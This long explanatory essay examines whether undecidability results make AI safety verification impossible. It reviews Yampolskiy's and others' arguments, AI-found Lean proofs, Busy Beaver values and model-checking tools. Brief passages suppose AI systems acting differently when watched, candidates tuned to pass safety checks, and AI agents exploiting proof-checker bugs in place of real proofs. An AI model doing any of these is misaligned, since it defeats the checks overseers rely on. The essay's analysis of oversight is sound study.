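Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, tries to prove that people cannot have both complete control of an advanced AI and complete safety. In the first proof, an AI that carries out every order literally is given the order "Disobey!" The AI obeys this order if and only if it disobeys it, so Yampolskiy argues that it is not under control either way.

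This shows that no person or machine can obey every possible order, because some orders, such as "Disobey!", contradict themselves. An AI that followed every consistent order and answered this one with an error message would be under control in every sense that an operator cares about. The paper also reprints a different argument, that someone could take a program that had been proved safe, remove its safeguards and distribute the result. That danger is real and is a reason to control who has access to such programs, but it doesn't cast doubt on the original proof.

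Yampolskiy accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe can be verified from its source code and is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". If verification were impossible because every verifier must itself be verified, it would be impossible here too, since the person reading the source code may make a mistake. He evidently considers ordinary care good enough for tic-tac-toe, but he demands certainty for superintelligence because he holds that partial safety means nothing when humanity's survival is at stake. This is a judgement about acceptable risk that doesn't depend on any impossibility theorem. Even someone who accepted all the theorems could prefer a one-in-a-million risk to a one-in-ten risk.

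In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected dozens of such results in a table that shows whether each is proved. They list the uncontainability of superintelligence as proved. For the uncontrollability of AI, they write that the proof is not rigorous and holds "under degenerate conditions". They mark as unproved the claim that AI is unexplainable and all but one version of the claim that it is incomprehensible. They conclude that results like Gödel's and Turing's rule out 100% guarantees of security, which is much weaker than ruling out safety.

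### From worst cases to "unsolvable"

Yao (2025) makes stronger claims in *The Alignment Trap*, including that safe AI based on machine learning is logically impossible. Yao argues that people use machine learning only when they cannot write down all the rules for a task, but that teaching a system to be safe takes a comprehensive set of examples, which only someone who knew all the rules could produce. However, the rules for doing a task safely can be much easier to write down than the rules for doing it well. For example, nobody can write down everything a good driver does, but a rule never to exceed 30 kilometres an hour is easy to state and enforce.

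Yao also claims that safe systems have measure zero among all possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. Even if safe systems do have measure zero, that matters only to someone who picks systems at random. A number chosen at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly 0.5, but anyone can write down 0.5. Yao's remaining claim about verification is that checking a policy's safety is coNP-complete, meaning that the problem is in coNP and is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. This is a worst-case result for systems flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs.

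*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) draws on Alfonseca and colleagues, Agarwal and Yao to argue that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions. It is a position paper and contains no new theorem. Großmann is more careful than most of the cited sources, and states explicitly that worst-case results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. However, the paper overstates one result when it credits Alfonseca and colleagues with showing that no program can decide, while a system is running, whether an action will cause harm. Their theorem is about predicting a complete run from a program and its input.

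Ball and colleagues, whom Großmann also cites, constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. As with HaltHarm, this limits how well inputs can be filtered, but it is closer to current practice because it applies to language models and fast filters. The result shows that such models can exist, but not how common they are among the models people use.

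Most of Großmann's arguments for calling alignment unsolvable do not rely on computability, and would be just as strong if the halting problem were decidable. Training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and models may behave differently when they can detect that they are being watched. Rare failures also add up, so a system that fails once in a billion uses and is used a billion times a day will fail about once a day. These are good reasons to doubt that testing alone will make AI safe.

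Großmann also questions Alfonseca and colleagues' initial assumption that harm can be defined exactly. Suppose an AI system helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later, a new pathogen appears that relies on a very similar interaction, and the same help could now be used to make a weapon. The program has not changed, so a verifier that examined only its code could not have told the two situations apart.

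## Why the limits weigh differently on performing and on verifying

The theorems about halting and semantic properties apply to every program, whether it writes proofs, drives a car or checks other programs for safety. They hinder the checker more because people hold it to a stricter standard.

An AI system's ability at a task depends on how well it does on the instances that arise. Like a mathematician, it may guess, sometimes fail, give up after an hour, or switch to an easier problem that serves the same purpose. But a guarantee about a given system has the form "for every input x, the system's behaviour on x has property P", and one bad input makes it false. Whoever gives the guarantee also can't assume that the inputs will be typical, because someone may choose an input, or design a whole system, to defeat the check.

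### When rare errors matter

Suppose developers produce 1,000 unsafe candidate systems, and each independently has a 1% chance of passing a safety check. About ten will pass, and the chance that at least one does is over 99.99% (1 − 0.99^1,000). If the developers also have ten safe candidates, all of which pass, about half of the approved systems are unsafe. The check would have to pass only about one in 100,000 unsafe candidates to bring the chance of approving any of the 1,000 below 1%.

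The chance that at least one candidate passes depends on whether their results are independent. If all 1,000 candidates share one flaw that the check either catches or misses, there is a 99% chance that none passes and a 1% chance that all do, though the average is still ten. Developers who learn from each rejection what the check looks for, and adjust the next candidate accordingly, can raise the chance of passing far above 1% per attempt, even if they never meant to deceive anyone.

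If a theorem prover fails on 1% of 1,000 theorems, its proofs of the other 990 are still valid, and it can try the remaining ten again. Even if each attempt at a theorem has only a 1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have an over 99.99% chance of producing at least one proof, and a proof checker can discard the failed attempts.

When a system performs a task, occasional mistakes are tolerable only if somebody notices them in time to do something about them. An autopilot that crashed on 1% of flights would be useless, and so would a prover that gave false proofs to people who couldn't check them. A safety check that wrongly passes a system gives no sign that anything is wrong.

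Something close to this happened in 2026 with Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to reject every wrong proof. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that for years people found very few bugs that could let a wrong proof through. Then AI models became good at finding bugs, and there was a brief spike in those found in the kernel and in other checkers. Some users also began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked to. But bugs that honest users would almost never hit became urgent once AI could search for them, so he wrote a checker and proved that it never accepts a false statement.

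### AI proofs of open problems

Turing proved that no program can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable. If this limit kept machines from doing mathematics well, we should have seen evidence of that by now.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, in 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all the files compiled, that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results they depend on. That checker took less than 28 minutes for the whole proof, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic,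 again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions. The question concerns two functions of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in its first row and c and d in its second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both functions use one product for every way of picking one entry from each row and column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. The number of products grows very quickly with the size of the table, but a well-known shortcut gives the determinant without computing them all. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the permanent has no such shortcut, at least for methods that only add and multiply.

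Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that, by Anthropic's proof, the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n-by-n table grows at least as fast as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c. This bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, because n^k equals 2^(k·log n). It is still far below the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method uses. Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, and that both proofs end with a diagonalization, the kind of self-defeating construction used to prove the halting problem undecidable.

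A day later OpenAI settled a question from the late 1960s about how fast the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows with n. It grows roughly as n^(9/4), compared with n³ for the method taught in schools. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected proving any such lower bound above n² to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ.

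These successes are consistent with Turing's theorem, because the AI systems needed only one proof each for a few statements, not a method that works for every statement. Mathematicians had chosen those statements, usually because they seemed true and there was some hope of proving them. We can't tell from the successes how often similar searches fail, since companies have more reason to announce a proof than a failed attempt. Fortnow thinks that settling P versus NP is still "far out of reach for man or machine".

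Beliefs about which problems are hard have also proved unreliable. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability, a standard NP problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. Aaronson then lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. People who argue from complexity theory that AI must soon stop improving usually rely on conjectures like these.

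The proofs also show that checking can be faster than understanding. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the first proof one day after its release. Rubinstein's guide to the argument had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen intermediate claims that it did not prove. When OpenAI published 372 results on 6 October, some of them with Lean proofs, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, observed that people apparently understood almost none of them yet. They could still be confident of the results that had Lean proofs, but for the others they had only the written papers to rely on. One result with a Lean proof was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked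 on it for years and found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI.

### What no agent can compute

Some tasks are impossible for any agent that runs on a computer, however capable. The basic example is predicting perfectly whether any given program will halt, and several idealised forms of intelligence include this ability. As far as anyone knows, such tasks are impossible for people too. As Turing complained, the claim that people can do them has only ever been asserted without proof.

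No program can find the shortest description of every string, meaning the shortest program that prints it, or even compute that description's length. If a program could compute the length, it could be built into a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose shortest description is longer than a billion bits. The second program would itself be a description of that string, which is a contradiction if it is shorter than a billion bits. If it isn't, the billion can be replaced with a large enough number, because writing down a larger number takes hardly any extra space.

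Compression software works well despite these limits. A program that reproduces a large file from a small one proves that the large file has a short description. Proving that no shorter description exists is harder. Gregory Chaitin showed that for any sound formal system, there is a length such that the system can't prove of any particular string that its shortest description exceeds that length, even though this is true of all but finitely many strings.

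Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method of prediction in the 1960s that uses every possible description at once. Given a string x of observed bits, it considers every program whose output begins with x and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). The total weight is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

and the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. After 01010101, for example, a program that prints 01 forever gets a large weight. A program that prints 01 four times and then only 1s is longer, and if it is ten bits longer it counts for 1/1,024 as much.

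This method learns fast. If the data come from any source that a program can describe, even a random one, the expected sum of the method's squared errors over an infinite sequence is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest such program. For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the bound is about 350, so the predictions must become nearly perfect. But computing M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually print x, including those that have run for a long time without printing anything. Running more programs for longer raises the total towards M(x), but there is no general way to tell how close it is.

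AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. The agent considers every program that could be its environment and fits its observations so far, weights each by length as Solomonoff's method does, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing well. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason as Solomonoff's method. Hutter also described a computable version that considers only programs up to a length l and runs each for at most t steps. Each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, which is infeasible even when l is 300 bits, about enough for 37 letters of text.

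Joel Veness and colleagues built a much cruder approximation of AIXI, which learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. An approximation can be good enough for the problems it faces without coming near the ideal. The uncomputability of AIXI rules out an agent that is optimal in Hutter's sense, but it does not limit how far a real system can surpass people, who are not optimal either.

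### Busy Beaver values

Tibor Radó's Busy Beaver function, S(n), is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take from a blank tape before it halts. If you knew S(n), you could decide whether any such machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. No program can decide this for every n, so no program can compute S(n) for every n.

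The fifth value is the 1989 record of 47,176,870 steps, which the Busy Beaver Challenge confirmed in 2024. No new Busy Beaver value had been determined for over 40 years. The hard part was proving that no other five-state machine runs longer and then halts. There are about 17 trillion rule tables with five states, but many behave identically because their runs never use some of the rules. The collaboration had to consider far fewer because it filled in a rule only when a run needed it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, that decides whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts.

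General tests identified most of the five-state machines that never halt. One test detects machines that return to an earlier configuration, and another detects machines that repeat the same pattern further along the tape. Each test is sound but incomplete. A few machines passed undetected through every general test, and people had to find a separate proof for each. Together, the tests and separate proofs covered every five-state machine, a result that no theorem had ruled out.

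The sixth value is still unknown. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, finding it requires solving a problem that resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about what happens when one repeatedly applies a simple rule to a whole number. A six-state machine called Antihydra, discovered in June 2024, in effect does the following:

1. Start with the number 8 and a score of 0.
2. If the number is even, add 2 to the score. If it is odd, subtract 1.
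3. If the score is now −1, halt. Otherwise, multiply the number by 1.5, round down and go back to step 2.

The number runs through 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. If odd and even numbers turn up like heads and tails, the score rises by half a point per round on average. After a million rounds it would be about 500,000, and the chance that it would ever fall back to −1 would be less than 1 in 10^100,000. A forecaster would therefore do well to bet that Antihydra runs forever, but nobody can guarantee that it does, because nobody has proved it.

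The longest-running six-state machine known to halt, found in June 2025, takes more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. 10↑↑10↑↑8 is a tower with that many tens, and the full expression is a tower with as many tens as that. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) points out that writing such numbers in standard notation is physically impossible. Even if someone proved that no halting six-state machine runs longer, nobody could use the sixth busy beaver number to test other machines by running them.

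For larger machines, the usual axioms of mathematics are not enough to determine S. In October 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, drew attention to a 230-state machine that halts if and only if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is inconsistent. Suppose that ZFC is consistent and could prove that S(230) is some particular number N. It could also prove, by following the computation, that this machine is still running after N steps. It would then have proved that the machine never halts, and therefore that ZFC is consistent, which contradicts Gödel's second theorem. So ZFC, if consistent, can't establish the value of S(230). Mathematicians who adopt stronger axioms might establish it, but whatever axioms they choose will fail to determine S for some larger machine.

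AI systems have helped locate this boundary. The next month, theHigherGeometer quoted a report that someone had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, another set theory, is inconsistent. GPT-6 Astra produced the informal idea behind part of the proof, and Claude Fable 5.2 formalized it in Lean.

### When one AI reads another's code

Verifying is itself a task that an AI may do well or badly, so the distinction between performing and verifying can't be entirely sharp. An online forum post, *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much from studying AI source code*, raises this issue for thought experiments in decision theory, many of which assume that one agent can predict another's decision by reading its source code. The post objects that by Rice's theorem no agent can do this reliably for arbitrary code, and that an agent can't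 even analyse its own code this way.

The first part is correct, even for superhuman agents. But an agent can still prove things about specific programs, as one reply on the forum points out, and it can refuse to trust any program it doesn't understand. It will miss some good partners, but no bad one will fool it if its proofs are sound. This gives agents that want to be trusted a reason to write readable code.

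An agent can tell that another agent will act as it does just by comparing their two texts, which is a syntactic test, so the claim about copies goes too far. If the texts match, the two programs give the same output on the same input, whatever that output is. For example, an agent could have the rule "cooperate if the other program's text is identical to mine, and otherwise refuse". Two copies of this agent will always cooperate with each other. The rule is fragile, because one extra space in the other program makes the agent refuse.

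So the difference lies in the standard a task must meet, not in whether the task is performing or verifying. An AI that catches 95% of the faults in the code it reviews performs well, even though it is verifying. If attackers study which faults it misses, that rate soon gives little assurance. The same happens in other tasks where an opponent chooses the instances, such as filtering spam or breaking codes. An AI trying to make certain that its successor will keep its goals needs a guarantee as much as a human regulator does.

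### Choosing systems that are easy to verify

Undecidability concerns arbitrary programs, but a developer who wants a guarantee can usually choose which system to build. This considerably weakens the asymmetry between performing and verifying.

Having many candidates helps if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never passes an unsafe design. Suppose such a verifier is so weak that it passes a safe design only 1% of the time. If developers submit 1,000 independent safe designs, the probability that at least one passes is over 99.99%. False alarms waste time and money but don't compromise safety as wrong approvals do, so a developer with many designs can tolerate a great many false alarms.

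Some programming languages build in this kind of choice. Every program that Coq accepts is certain to halt, as another reply to the forum post notes. To guarantee this, Coq also rejects some programs that would have halted. By another diagonal argument, no language of this kind can express every function that always-halting programs compute, but programmers can still write most useful programs within the restriction.

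Structure can also make a claim about every input easy to check. Fortnow gives an example from the theory behind VP ≠ VNP. For circuits made of AND and OR gates, with inputs that may be negated, deciding whether any input makes the output true is NP-complete even when the circuits are very shallow. For circuits that add and multiply, the corresponding question is whether the polynomial they compute is ever nonzero, and a few random tests can answer it. A polynomial of degree 100 that isn't zero everywhere equals zero for at most 1 in 10,000 random choices of whole-number inputs between 1 and 1,000,000, so three independent tests all miss it with a probability of at most one in a trillion. Nobody can design a circuit to evade this check, because the checker picks the numbers after the design is fixed.

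Developers can choose which system to build, but they choose large neural networks for what they can do, and nobody knows whether a system that is easy to verify could do as much. Outside auditors, regulators, and AIs dealing with unfamiliar agents have to take the system they are given. The worst case remains a real possibility for them, particularly if the other side stands to gain from passing the check.

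### Size and missing specifications

Real computers are finite, so in practice size usually stops a verifier before undecidability does. But size alone does not always rule out verification. A computer checked a proof of 17 million lines, far too long for a person to check, in under half an hour, because the work of checking a proof depends on its length and not on how many cases it covers.

A missing specification is often the worse problem. Two of the four criteria that the Lean and Mathlib communities applied to the Riemann hypothesis concerned the statement rather than the proof. Experts had to have vetted the formal version of the hypothesis, and independent tools had to confirm that Alpöge's files proved exactly that version. A correct proof of a slightly different statement would not have established the hypothesis. Mathematicians have had an exact statement of the hypothesis since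 1859, but there is no comparable statement of "this system will not harm people".

A system can often perform a task that nobody has fully specified. People can tell a good translation from a bad one, although nobody can write down a complete definition of a good translation, and developers can train a system on those judgements. But guaranteeing that every future translation will be good would require such a definition.

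These obstacles would remain even if the halting problem were decidable. A perfect halting tester would settle the Riemann hypothesis, which is equivalent to the claim that a certain program never stops. It could also determine whether an AI system with a fixed program would ever issue a harmful command, but people would first have to list the harmful commands and describe everything the system would receive as input.

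## Model checking: searching every reachable state

In model checking, engineers describe a system and its surroundings as a finite model and write the property they want as an exact formula. A program called a model checker then searches every state the model can reach. If it finds no violation, it has proved the property for the model. If it finds one, it prints a counterexample trace, the list of steps that leads to the violation. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson developed the method in 1981, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis discovered it independently, according to Clarke and Lerda's *Model Checking*.

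Because the model has finitely many states, the search always ends in principle, but it may take far too long. The proof covers only what the engineers put into the model.

### Safety and liveness

A state records the value of every variable at one moment, including the point each process has reached in its program. A run is a sequence of states. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators that describe the order of states in a run. G means "in every state from now on", F means "now or in some later state", and X means "in the next state".

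A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Suppose that two processes, A and B, share a printer, and call the part of each program that uses the printer its critical section. If a means "A is in its critical section" and b means the same for B, the formula

G ¬(a ∧ b)

requires that they never both use the printer at once. Any violation of a safety property shows up after a finite number of steps.

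A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. If w means "A is waiting for the printer", the formula

G (w → F a)

requires that whenever A is waiting, it gets the printer sooner or later. No finite run can violate this, because A might still get the printer at the next step. In a finite model, a violation therefore takes the form of a path into a loop that the system can repeat forever without ever serving A.

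### Two processes and a lock

Suppose processes A and B try to take turns using a lock, which is either free or taken. Each process tests the lock until the lock is found free, sets it to "taken" and enters its critical section, then leaves and frees the lock. At any time, each process is about to test, about to set, or in its critical section, so the model has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible states.

The checker starts from the initial state, finds every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on. After four steps it finds this violation:

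| Step | A | B | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | about to test | about to test | free |
| 1. A tests the lock | about to set | about to test | free |
| 2. B tests the lock | about to set | about to set | free |
| 3. A sets the lock | critical section | about to set | taken |
| 4. B sets the lock | critical section | critical section | taken |

The search passes through only eight other states on the way. Ordinary testing could easily miss the fault, because it appears only if B tests the lock in the brief gap after A tests it and before A sets it.

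Many processors have an instruction that tests and sets a lock in one indivisible step. If both processes use this instruction, the model can reach only three states: both processes outside with the lock free, A inside with the lock taken, and B inside with the lock taken. All three are safe, so the checker has proved the safety property for runs of any length.

The liveness property still fails, because B can take the lock, free it and take it again forever while A waits. The checker would report this loop. The engineers could then add a queue, or assume in the model that A eventually gets a turn. With that assumption, the proof holds only for computers that satisfy it.

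### State explosion and decision diagrams

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables and processes. Twenty processes sharing the faulty lock have 2 × 3^20 possible states, about 7 billion. A model with 300 yes-or-no variables has about 2 × 10^90 states. Researchers call this the state explosion problem, and most work on model checking since the 1980s has been on ways to get around it.

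One solution is to store a set of states as a formula instead of listing its members. A binary decision diagram represents such a formula as a compact flowchart. The flowchart tests the variables one at a time in a fixed order, and identical parts share a single copy. For example, the set of all states in which the first of 300 binary variables is off has about 10^90 members, but its diagram needs only one test.

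The checker begins with the diagram for the initial states, computes a diagram for all states one step away, adds it to the first, and repeats until no new states appear. The result covers every reachable state, so the method can prove a property as well as find violations. *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) reported verifying models with more than 10^20 states, at a time when methods that listed states individually could handle about 10^8 at most. Later refinements handled more than 10^120 states.

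These counts are less impressive than they look, because a diagram is small only if the set has a regular structure and the variables are in a good order. Take the condition that both variables are on in at least one of 20 pairs. If partners are next to each other in the order, the diagram has 42 nodes. If all the first partners come before all the second partners, it has over two million, because it must record which first partners were on.

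Decision diagrams also need a fixed number of variables. The same search on a program with an unlimited counter might add new states in every round and never finish.

### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking looks only at runs of up to k steps. It describes all of them with one formula:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

Here I holds for initial states, T holds for two states if the system can step from one to the other, and Bad holds for states that violate the property. A SAT solver then searches for true-or-false values of the variables that make the whole formula true. A solution is a counterexample. For the faulty lock, there is no solution when k is 3, but when k is 4 the solver finds a run like the one in the table.

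If no solution exists, the property holds for the first k steps but may fail in longer runs. The result is a full proof if no run goes beyond the bound, which tools can also check. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's bounded checker for the programming language Rust. One of its examples is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers, which never repeats its loop more than 93 times. A bound of 94 would therefore cover every case, but the solver had not finished after an hour.

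When a program has loops with no limit, raising k step by step will eventually expose any safety violation, given enough time and memory, but the search may never end if the program is correct. Whether such a program has a violation is therefore semi-decidable, just as halting is.

### Induction and IC3

Induction can prove that a property holds throughout runs of every length without tracing each run. This only requires showing that the property holds at the start and that no step leads from a state with the property to a state without it.

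Many true properties fail the second test. The repaired lock model has a possible state in which A is in its critical section but the lock is free. The property holds in this state because the two processes are not both inside, but B could then take the lock and enter. Although the system never reaches this state, the property alone does not exclude it. Induction succeeds with the stronger condition that the processes are never both inside and the lock is taken whenever one of them is. Logicians call a condition that passes both tests an inductive invariant.

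IC3, an algorithm that Aaron Bradley published in 2011, looks for these stronger conditions automatically. It works roughly like this:

1. Keep a list of conditions that hold in every state reachable within one step, within two steps, and so on.
2. Ask a SAT solver for a state that meets the current conditions and can step to a violation.
3. If earlier conditions show that the system cannot reach that state in time, add a condition that excludes it and as many similar states as possible. Otherwise, work backwards from it. A chain that gets back to an initial state is a counterexample.
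4. Stop with a proof when the conditions for some number of steps are the same as those for one step more.

IC3 can thus prove or refute a property. It always finishes on a finite model, though it may take too long to be practical. Versions for infinite-state programs may keep adding conditions forever, for instance when the tool's language cannot express the necessary invariant.

An invariant also serves as a certificate, since checking it takes a few solver queries and no search through the states. People can supply the invariant themselves. When Delmas and colleagues gave Kani one for Euclid's loop, Kani finished in 0.54 seconds, but they proved only that the result is positive. The invariant also implies that the result divides both inputs, but the solver could not derive this on its own.

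### Abstraction refined by counterexamples

Another approach replaces the program with a simpler one that tracks only a few facts. The simpler program must allow every run of the original and may allow extra ones. If the simpler program has no violation, neither does the original. A violation in the simpler program may be spurious, meaning the original has no such run. Abstract interpretation also uses such over-approximations, but the facts to track are usually fixed in advance.

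Microsoft's SLAM, a checker for C programs, automated the choice of facts. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* illustrates this with code that acquires a lock if x > 0, does some work, and then releases the lock if x > 0. The rule is that a program must alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock.

1. The first simplified program tracks only whether the lock is taken. It knows nothing about x, so it allows either outcome at each test.
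2. The search finds a violation in which the program skips the acquisition but performs the release.
3. SLAM checks whether the original could do this. It would need a value of x that is greater than 0 at the second test but not at the first, and x has not changed in between, so no such run exists.
4. SLAM adds the fact "x > 0" to the simplified program and searches again. This time it finds no violation, which proves that the original obeys the rule.

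This procedure, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, can prove a property or find a real violation. Each round removes the spurious run that prompted it, but there may be infinitely many others. Suppose a program adds 1 to both x and y as many times as a user wants, then subtracts 1 from both until x is 0, and then checks that y is 0. The tool might refine its abstraction for x = 1, then x = 2, then x = 3, and so on, without ever finding the fact it needs, that x and y are always equal.

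### Checking Windows drivers

Microsoft built SLAM into a tool called Static Driver Verifier, which checked whether Windows device drivers followed the rules for calling the operating system. The first version found an average of one real bug per driver in 30 sample drivers that Microsoft had already tested well. While developing Windows 7, Microsoft ran the tool after all its other tests and found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers.

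In one run, the tool checked 100 drivers against 80 rules each. The 8,000 checks took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, with a limit of 20 minutes per check. The procedure can run forever, but over 97% of these checks ended within the limit in either a bug or a pass. Drivers were a favourable case because the largest had only about 30,000 lines and most of the rules concerned the order of calls rather than complicated data. SLAM could not handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, or prove properties that depended on the structure of linked data in memory.

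A driver does nothing until Windows calls it, so the team had to write a simplified model of Windows by hand. SLAM checks each counterexample against both the driver and this model, so an inaccurate model can still cause false alarms. On older-style drivers, 10% of the reported defects were false. A model that leaves out something Windows does can also hide a bug. Writing the rules was hard too, and a senior manager remarked early on that it took a PhD. By 2009 the team had better guidelines, and software engineers and interns with no background in verification had written or revised about 150 of the 210 rules.

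Microsoft has since retired the tool. In Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement*, the driver team says it will concentrate on CodeQL, which lets developers search code for patterns as if it were a database. CodeQL works on more kinds of driver projects and makes new checks easier to write, but it does not search every state. The announcement does not report any failure of the theory behind the retired tool. Maintaining a proof tool takes staff who could instead work on tools that take less work and find many of the same bugs.

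### Bounded checking at Amazon

Amazon has made bounded checking part of ordinary software development. *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020) reports that one engineer and two interns took 24 weeks to prove that 171 functions of a widely used C library never misuse memory, for example by writing past the end of an array. They also found and fixed 83 problems. Because they checked that no loop exceeds its bound, the results are proofs and not just failed searches for bugs.

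Kani has found eleven bugs in four projects that testing had missed. One was in Amazon's implementation of the internet protocol QUIC, in a calculation that goes wrong only near the point where a number needs two bytes instead of one. A fuzzer, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs, tried 16,777,216 of them in over ten minutes without triggering the bug. Kani found it in 20 seconds. In a time-management library, Kani found a missing plus sign. An existing test checked for the wrong value because its author had copied that value from the faulty program.

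The largest effort so far targets Rust's standard library, which has about 34,000 functions. In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, Cook, Delmas and colleagues (2026) automatically generated 16,748 checks. Kani successfully completed 11,970 (71%). The other 4,778 failed because of time limits, missing models or unsupported features. A pass rules out certain memory errors, but not data races or wrong answers. Many of the functions that passed were simple.

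The engineer also has to write assumptions that limit which inputs Kani checks. If the assumptions contradict one another, no inputs remain and every property passes. Delmas and colleagues therefore advise reviewing assumptions as carefully as the code.

### The 2026 verification competition

SV-COMP, an annual competition, shows more broadly what automatic tools can do. Beyer and Strejček (2026) report the latest results in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*. Each task pairs a program with a property, such as "always terminates" or "never overflows". The competition had 36,402 tasks for C programs, and a tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory for each. Together, the tools used all the methods above, often several at once, and some relied mainly on abstract interpretation.

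These were the top three tools across all C tasks:

| Tool | Solved | Not solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 16,550 (45%) | 19,852 (55%) | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | 21,632 (59%) | 14,770 (41%) | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 16,158 (44%) | 20,244 (56%) | 2 | 3 |

UAutomizer won despite solving fewer tasks than CPAchecker, because the score weights every category equally, whatever its size. The tasks counted as unsolved include several hundred per tool that the tool answered correctly but for which no other program could confirm the evidence.

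Tools that always answer would make far more mistakes than these did. The scoring discourages guessing, since a wrong proof loses 32 points and a correct one earns 2. Even so, UAutomizer passed three faulty programs while correctly proving 11,686 good ones. A tool can make such mistakes even if its method is sound, because its implementation can have bugs.

The best tool for termination, PROTON, solved 1,780 of 2,146 tasks, or 83%, with one false alarm and no wrong proofs. These tasks are instances of the halting problem or close relatives of it, so tools can be useful even when the general problem is undecidable. On code from real software systems, such as Linux drivers, the winner solved only 44%. Neither figure is an estimate for software in general, because the people who build verifiers also contribute and select many of the tasks.

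### AI agents and learned policies

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and engineers now often train a neural network as the policy. The outcome of an action is usually uncertain, so the natural model is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build and check such models with the widely used tool Storm.

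Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, and the checker can compute the probability of success. Suppose that a robot tries to dock. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, wrecks the robot with probability 0.05, and otherwise changes nothing. If the policy is to keep trying, the probability p of eventually docking satisfies

p = 0.8 + 0.15p,

which gives p = 0.8/0.85, or about 0.94. The requirement "dock with probability at least 0.95", written P≥0.95 [F docked], therefore fails. Storm solves systems of such equations, with one unknown for each state. Simulation would only estimate the answer from a sample of runs.

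The same method works for language models. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a tool that describes each state to a language model in a prompt and uses the reply as the action. The language models did worse at these tasks than conventionally trained policies. In November 2026, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* applied model checking to policies that language models had written. The checker, COOL-MC, starts in the initial state, gets the policy's action, adds the states that could follow, and repeats this for each new state. Storm can also compute the best probability that any policy could achieve, which shows how far a given policy falls short.

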